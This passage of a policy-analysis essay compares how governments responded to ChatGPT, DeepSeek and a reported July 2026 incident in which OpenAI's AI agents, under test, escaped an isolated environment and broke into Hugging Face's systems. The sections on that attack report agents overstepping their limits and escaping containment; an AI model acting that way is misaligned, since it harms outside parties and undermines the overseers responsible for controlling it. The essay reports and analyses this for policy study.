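The wider argument in Washington was about computer chips. The law firm Mintz (2025) described calls from lawmakers and technology companies for stronger controls on chip exports, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal standards for AI.

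DeepSeek's success could support arguments for or against export controls. A Chinese company had built a strong model despite the October 2022 American controls, so perhaps they were hurting American chip makers for little benefit. But DeepSeek had used chips that the early controls still allowed, and stronger models might need far more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for tighter controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek's costs were in line with the expected fall in prices, and that the most capable future systems would need millions of chips. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese rivals could not get those chips.

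The administration did not settle the argument. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement that halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, and in July it reversed that decision.

Trump had chosen to speed up AI development before DeepSeek became famous. He had already announced the infrastructure plan, and on 23 January, two days before the weekend when the app climbed the chart, he ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan. Mintz thought that DeepSeek made it uncertain whether the White House would keep its expected hands-off approach. The action plan published that July, *Winning the Race*, mostly proposed removing regulation and building data centres faster. DeepSeek gave the president a better argument for a policy he already had, much as Birkland would expect of a focusing event.

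The people explaining the event to governments had also changed their message. In the spring of 2023, scientists and company heads told British ministers that ChatGPT's successors might be dangerous. In January 2025, the US president and many technology executives talked about a foreign competitor. Users had much the same experience both times, so trying a chatbot probably does not by itself push a country towards regulation.

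DeepSeek's effect differed from ChatGPT's in degree, since ChatGPT's launch had also made rival companies hurry and some European governments want models from their own countries. DeepSeek's release showed competitors that they could build a good language model cheaply, the kind of lesson the Franck Report had warned about, but people who used the chatbot learned nothing new about the dangers.

### An attack that people read about

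Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It had not directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The damage was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected to tests of hacking ability, and that Hugging Face found no effect on customers' other material. But the agents had broken into a real company, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that the experience "felt very weird and unprecedented".

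The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's launch does, because it harmed a particular victim. It also avoided much of the difficulty Compton raised in 1945 about a harmless demonstration. On 26 August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

Hugging Face was a real business with customers, unlike the invented trading firm in Apollo Research's Bletchley demonstration. The agents were in a test that called for hacking, which explains why they were trying to hack something but not why they attacked a company outside the test.

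### What was already moving before July

Washington had begun to pay more attention to powerful models before the attack. On 2 June, after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Trump issued an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), it aims to harden government and private computer systems and protect American technology from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). Also in June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of several frontier-model safety bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

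*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the incident. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and that date made it look like a response to the attack. The attack cannot have prompted it unless officials had private warning or opened the case in the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

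### September in Congress

Other reactions are more clearly linked to the Hugging Face breach. On 3 September, seven weeks after the company disclosed it, Gottheimer joined Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, in proposing security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presents their bill as a response to the breach. Gottheimer had earlier wanted DeepSeek off government devices.

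On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the company the next day. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry and governments to coordinate on the speed of development.

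Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its three main parts: a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The power to block models resembles the licensing that Sam Altman recommended to senators in 2023, but it might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents escaped during a test inside OpenAI rather than after a release.

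The timing was poor for a large bill. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman, the main witness in May 2023, declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". But the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. Some still made the argument for speed that had followed DeepSeek, even after an attack by an American company's own agents.

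### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before that hearing, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now runs his AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

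The accord has no legal force. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves, though the accord's text leaves room for turning the measures into law later. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own. Rishi Sunak had used the same image in 2023 to argue that governments should do the testing. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

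Trump also signed an order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that a new name did nothing about the risks. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, a Vietnamese news report, quotes him and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 25% of respondents approved of Trump's handling of AI.

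The accord resembles the pledges that Biden collected in July 2023, which also carried no penalty, but the companies later attached dates to it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what they agreed on 3 December:

- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls;
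- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not enter "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fairly describes what happened in July, and it is the best evidence that the attack shaped the accord's contents. The companies will still hire their own auditors, and no official can punish a company that misses a deadline.

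The attack was also only one of the pressures on the White House in the weeks before the elections. Hürriyet Daily News mentions fears about jobs and local anger over data centres, which use a lot of electricity, water and land. OpenAI had announced a day earlier that it was holding back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it had not met safety standards in internal tests. That decision was closer to the restraint Franck's committee had in mind than anything OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch.

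### November and early December

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll grouped AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so some of that concern was probably about electricity bills.

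*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that wants strong action on AI, gives more direct figures. Four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These figures do not measure how much opinion changed after July. Pew's longer series does not either, because its last reading, in June, came before the attack.

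Any new law will also need either Trump's signature or the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also had not agreed on who should do the work. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own powers.

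Outside Washington, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered support for a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories accept the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

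These points match the July attack much more closely than the Bletchley Declaration matched anything ChatGPT had done. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the two countries had signed at Bletchley. On sharing incident reports, the text commits the signatories only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

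Courts may act sooner than legislatures. On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order keeping its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he considers the company's practices a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change them.

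Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. As in Italy in 2023, an official enforcing an existing law acted before legislators did.

By early December, Congress was again arguing about chips, after a scandal at Nvidia revived worries that advanced chips were reaching China. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicted that Democrats would attempt new AI safety rules in 2027 and that Trump would resist them. Nearly five months after the attack, Congress had not passed a law in response.

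| | ChatGPT, November 2022 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned? | Yes as a product, no as a message to governments | Yes as a product, no as a message to governments | No; agents escaped from a test |
| Harm | Minor and scattered, such as false answers and leaked chat titles | No obvious harm to users; concern about their data | A break-in at one company, with limited damage |
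| Who experienced it | Tens of millions of users within two months | Millions of users within days | Two companies; everyone else read about it |
| Early official response | US House resolution after eight weeks; Italian order after four months | Trump's "wake-up call" after one week; Italian order after ten days | House bill after seven weeks; Senate inquiry a week later |
| Direction of policy | Towards duties and testing for the strongest models, and towards public investment | Towards faster American development, with limits on the Chinese app | Towards audits, internal controls and incident reporting, mostly voluntary by December 2026 |

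## How much of the 2023 response ChatGPT caused

ChatGPT may have caused much of what governments did in 2023, even though DeepSeek's launch led mostly to calls for speed. The table lists what each government had under way before 30 November 2022, who cited ChatGPT, what changed, and what remained in late 2026.

| Government | Under way before the launch | Who cited ChatGPT | What changed in 2023 | What remained in late 2026 |
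|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Hearings since at least 2016, a 2020 law on AI research, about 130 bills in 2021 | Senators, repeatedly, at the May hearing | More bills and hearings from January, but only one AI law | No law on powerful models |
| White House | Blueprint on rights, risk framework, chip controls | Officials in interviews, but not the order's principles or definitions | Company pledges in July, executive order in October | The pledges and a testing centre; Trump revoked the order |
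| Britain | Light rules, applied by existing regulators | The April press release on the taskforce | Summit and testing institute in November | The institute, without legal powers |
| EU: AI Act | Proposal of 2021, Council text on general-purpose systems | Parliament's press release in June | Duties on models whatever their use, agreed in December | Duties in force, with fines and recalls |
| EU: Italy | Privacy law in force since 2018 | The order concerned ChatGPT itself | Four weeks without the service, then new notices and an age question | The power to limit a service; a court annulled the fine |
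| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | Nobody by name in the final measures | Generative AI measures, drafted in April and in force from August | The measures |

Nearly all the binding measures in the table rely on laws or draft laws that predate ChatGPT's launch. Italy used the GDPR, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, the EU amended a proposal from 2021, and China extended the approach of rules it had signed five days before the launch. The White House pledges and the Bletchley Declaration, which are voluntary, were not based on earlier laws or drafts.

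This is partly because legislatures seldom write and pass an ambitious law within a year, so any such law ready for 2023 was bound to have been started before ChatGPT's release. California's 2025 law on the largest developers is an exception, since its drafting began after the release. But it took nearly three years, longer than the two years in which Birkland looks for an event's effects.

The table also leaves out governments that did little. Stanford HAI counted one AI-related law worldwide in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so most of the growth came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Legislators around the world talked about AI much more after the launch, but the count fell in 2023, and Stanford HAI judged only two of that year's laws to be mainly about AI. Countries published eight national AI strategies in 2023, down from a peak of 24 in 2019.

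### New, redirected or hurried

ChatGPT could have led a government to do something unlike anything officials there were preparing in October 2022. It could also have redirected a project they already had, or sped one up so that much the same policy arrived sooner.

Britain's response is the most likely to have been new policy. The public record shows no plan in 2022 for a summit on AI safety or an institute to test models, and the summit that a Lords committee had suggested in 2018 was about ethics. The White House pledges on testing are probably new as well. Italy's order was new only in that the chatbot it restricted had not existed before, and the officials who issued it were doing their ordinary work.

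The AI Act is the clearest case of ChatGPT redirecting policy. Its focus shifted from the uses of AI towards the models themselves, although the Council had already begun to make this shift.

ChatGPT's launch did not speed up the EU AI Act. Goba (2023), in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, reported in February that the European Parliament expected to vote on its draft in March, with final passage by the end of the year. Parliament voted in June, probably in part because its members were still arguing about general-purpose AI, and final adoption slipped into 2024. ChatGPT may have made the Act stricter and delayed it by a few months.

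Policymakers' hurry is easier to see in the White House, where officials said ChatGPT made an existing concern urgent, and in China, where the regulator published a new draft three months after its previous rules took effect. In Congress, much of the new activity also continued older work. APS News' *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023) describes House hearings meant to prepare a successor to the 2020 law on AI research, and a bill to give researchers computing power, which followed the advice of a task force Congress had already ordered. Those proposals were ready when attention to AI rose, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

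### What the government wrote before the launch

Knowing what officials paid attention to before ChatGPT's launch helps in judging how much changed. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, labelled each paragraph of the 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 with the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. He finished revising the study in October 2022, a month before the launch, so the launch could not have influenced it.

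Forty of the documents mentioned at least one event of what Schiff calls the traditional kind, such as a technical advance, a rival's military plans or the adoption of AI by industry. Only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Of the 274 mentions he counted, nearly 96% were traditional, leaving about a dozen for all public failures of AI, including wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes.

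The problem officials raised most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Schiff also found that the documents hardly mentioned public warnings about AI from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. By contrast, Biden's 2023 order required reports on models that might escape human control.

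That is a large change, but the study can't show when it happened because its data end almost two years before ChatGPT's launch. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is largely about harm to ordinary people, appeared in that gap. The sample covers mainly the executive branch, one person did all the labelling, and nobody seems to have repeated the study for the years after 2022. Schiff also defined a focusing event more broadly than Birkland did, which makes the near absence of scandals more striking.

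*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million tweets on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. It found that the public's interest rose before Congress's, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side. The public had no special influence on Congress's attention to ethics. If that still held in 2023, public discussion of ChatGPT would have made Congress notice AI without making it share the public's moral worries.

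### GPT-4, the open letters and Geoffrey Hinton

Several other events in the spring of 2023 could have influenced governments. Each counts as a separate cause only if it would have happened, and officials would have listened, without ChatGPT's launch. If reporters covered a warning about AI because ChatGPT had made AI famous, then ChatGPT influenced governments partly through that warning.

GPT-4 is the strongest alternative explanation for the policy response, because most of the decisions of 2023 came after its release on 14 March. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, and would have released it even without ChatGPT. APS News attributed the "frenzy of activity" in Congress to language models launched "this spring", which fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, released the previous November.

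But attention had already risen. Ted Lieu introduced his resolution in January, and the European Parliament's negotiators suggested treating some text generators as high-risk in February. Goba's article, also from February, quotes Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning: "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT". He thought himself better informed than most, and it had still surprised him. He belonged to a 32-member AI caucus, though, so ChatGPT was not what first interested him in AI. Three House committees or subcommittees were already planning to take up AI.

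GPT-4 also reached much of the public through ChatGPT, which offered it to paying subscribers as a better model. Without the November launch, OpenAI might have introduced GPT-4 in a new chatbot, as some staff had wanted. Google had been working on conversational models too. Without ChatGPT, people would therefore probably have had access to a similar program some months later, and the launch may matter less than the arrival of good public chatbots in general.

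The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March, called for a pause only on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Ritchie and colleagues note that it also called for new regulators, certification of AI systems and rules on who pays for harm. No leading laboratory paused, but the letter did affect politicians. The members of the European Parliament who promised rules for foundation models in April were responding to it, and they agreed with its main message while calling parts of it alarmist.

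The institute had organised open letters since 2015 and would probably have written a similar one after GPT-4 even without ChatGPT. It is less clear whether anyone in government would have responded. Hawking and Musk had given similar warnings in the years Schiff studied, and officials had barely recorded them. By March 2023 most American adults had heard of ChatGPT, so a journalist could explain the letter in a sentence. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as part of the fearful public discussion that followed the launch, which seems right.

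Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and had been thinking of retiring. He said recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. He knew Google's own models, so he might have reached that view without ChatGPT. His fame among computer scientists would have drawn some coverage in any year. But he resigned after Biden had told aides to make AI a top priority, and three days before the chief executives' meeting at the White House, so his resignation can have done little to start the American response.

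On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The timing fits the idea that the statement influenced Britain, since Rishi Sunak announced his summit about a week later. However, he had met the same three executives on 24 May, so the statement mostly made public what he had already heard in private.

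AI company bosses' warning of extinction made news partly because one of them ran the company behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 would have been released without ChatGPT's launch, and of all these events it would have mattered most without it. The letter and the statement would probably still have been published, but fewer people would have paid attention. Even if they depended on ChatGPT for that attention, they gave people a reason to fear the next model, which ChatGPT had not done, as the change in British policy that spring suggests.

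### Who uses a policy window

Company lobbying began before ChatGPT's launch, so the launch did not cause it. OpenAI had sent EU officials its argument about GPT-3 two months before ChatGPT's release. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's rules, in an article cited by *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes Google and Microsoft pressing the EU to regulate the businesses that build on a model instead of the model's maker. ChatGPT gave the companies more to lobby about and gave some of them easier access.

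Kingdon treated problems, proposed solutions and politics as three separate "streams", and called people who wait for a policy window with a solution ready "policy entrepreneurs". Khanal and colleagues apply this framework to ChatGPT's launch, which they argue favoured companies that were already influential in all three streams.

Khanal and colleagues describe the mechanisms on a poster about the paper. The companies influence which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, paying for academic work and running the platforms where news circulates. They influence the choice of solutions because governments already depend on their infrastructure, which makes a technical fix from the same supplier look cheap and feasible. They influence politics through lobbying, political money and staff who move between companies and government. The streams are then no longer independent, because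 the same firms can define a problem, sell the solution and press for its adoption.

DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* cites Google's 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had publicly raised concerns about the risks of new kinds of AI. This example shows that the industry had such power before ChatGPT. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the industry's power over the past decade.

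Events in Washington fit the argument fairly well. By mid-February 2023 a Microsoft executive had spent several days meeting members of Congress and other officials, and told Goba that the United States was months, not years, ahead of China. Dan Renberg, who co-led a law firm's government relations practice, told companies, trade associations and non-profits with a stake in AI that they "should be active at this time". Events in Britain fit it better, because three chief executives helped persuade Sunak to hold the summit.

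*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 congressional hearings. It reports that members began the year talking about a new agency and ended it preferring rules for each sector. IBM had asked for a similar approach in May, but OpenAI had asked for a new agency. Because large firms disagreed and Congress passed neither idea, the shift is weak evidence that companies got their way.

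Company influence explains the EU's response least well. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on other businesses, and France, Germany and Italy wanted voluntary codes, but the AI Act puts binding duties on the makers of models. Chinese companies got a much softer final text in 2023, but their government decided how far to soften it.

Groups other than companies also used the window. Specialists at think tanks had a compute threshold ready, Schumer's group had a spending figure from 2021, and the Future of Life Institute had a list of demands. All of them had a prepared proposal and someone in government willing to listen, as companies usually do. A large company can also better afford the fixed costs of complying with whatever rules result, so it has less to fear from a window than a small competitor. OpenAI, the firm that gained most, was not yet a Big Tech company by Khanal's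 definition, which requires a large digital platform.

The claim that a company influences every stream is hard to disprove, because the company's success and its silence can both count as evidence. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) describes the all-powerful company as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real firms resemble to different degrees. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that the team had expected more clashes between companies and governments than they found, and that public backlash can still stop a company.

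### Decisive, or only faster?

The best argument that ChatGPT was decisive starts from how little the technology changed. Developers had been able to use nearly the same models for most of a year, and officials did not react. Image generators were also open to the public in 2022, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues note that OpenAI's DALL·E drew considerably less public discussion. Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release as a free chatbot, members of Congress were using it to write resolutions, committees were planning hearings, and European negotiators were revising their law. None of the rival causes had occurred yet. People who worked on AI in Washington before and after the launch describe a sudden change, and the summit, the pledges and the testing institutes are hard to imagine in 2023 without it.

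All of that is consistent with the view that ChatGPT only sped things up. Laws and legislative mentions had been rising since 2016. The Council had put general-purpose systems in its text, and China had signed its rules on synthetic media, before either could have known the chatbot would succeed. Goldmann and Plümer found little change in how the European Parliament wrote about AI. The strongest models were improving anyway, and several companies were preparing chatbots. On this view, a later product would have caused the same alarm, and the summit might have taken place in 2024, perhaps in another country.

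The second argument is stronger for binding law, and the first for the attention that governments gave to the models themselves. But even if ChatGPT only sped up the response, a later release could have changed the outcome. The EU's negotiators were close to finishing, and a chatbot that appeared in 2024 would have come too late for the main text. Parliament might then have left the models to the Council's weaker rule, and changing a finished law takes years. In Washington, a year's delay would have pushed any executive order into an election year, leaving less time for it to take effect before Trump revoked it.

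### Evidence that would separate the two

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence of ChatGPT's effect. If the European Parliament's working papers from October 2022 already contained duties on models regardless of how they are used, ChatGPT would have had very little effect on the AI Act. If those duties first appear between December and early March, ChatGPT is the likely cause. If they appear only in April, GPT-4 and the pause letter are more likely causes. Drafts of Biden's order, and the calendars of the officials who wrote it, could be checked in the same way.

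Weekly counts of how often legislators mentioned AI would also be more useful than the yearly counts Stanford HAI publishes. A jump in January and February would point to ChatGPT, and one in late March to its rivals. Researchers could also split the mentions by topic. ChatGPT should have raised interest in chatbots and general models much more than in facial recognition or self-driving cars, while a general upward trend would have raised interest in all of them.

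Comparing countries with and without access is an unreliable way to measure ChatGPT's effect, because scientists used it even where it was prohibited. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found, in the words of its full title, that "ChatGPT is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited". Chinese officials could therefore have learned about the program from their own scientists too.

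A researcher could also repeat Schiff's study on federal documents from 2021 to 2024, using his categories and at least two readers. If scandals and expert warnings were already appearing more often in 2021 and 2022, the launch continued a trend. If they stayed rare until early 2023 and then multiplied, it would be much harder to say that ChatGPT only sped up what officials were already going to do.
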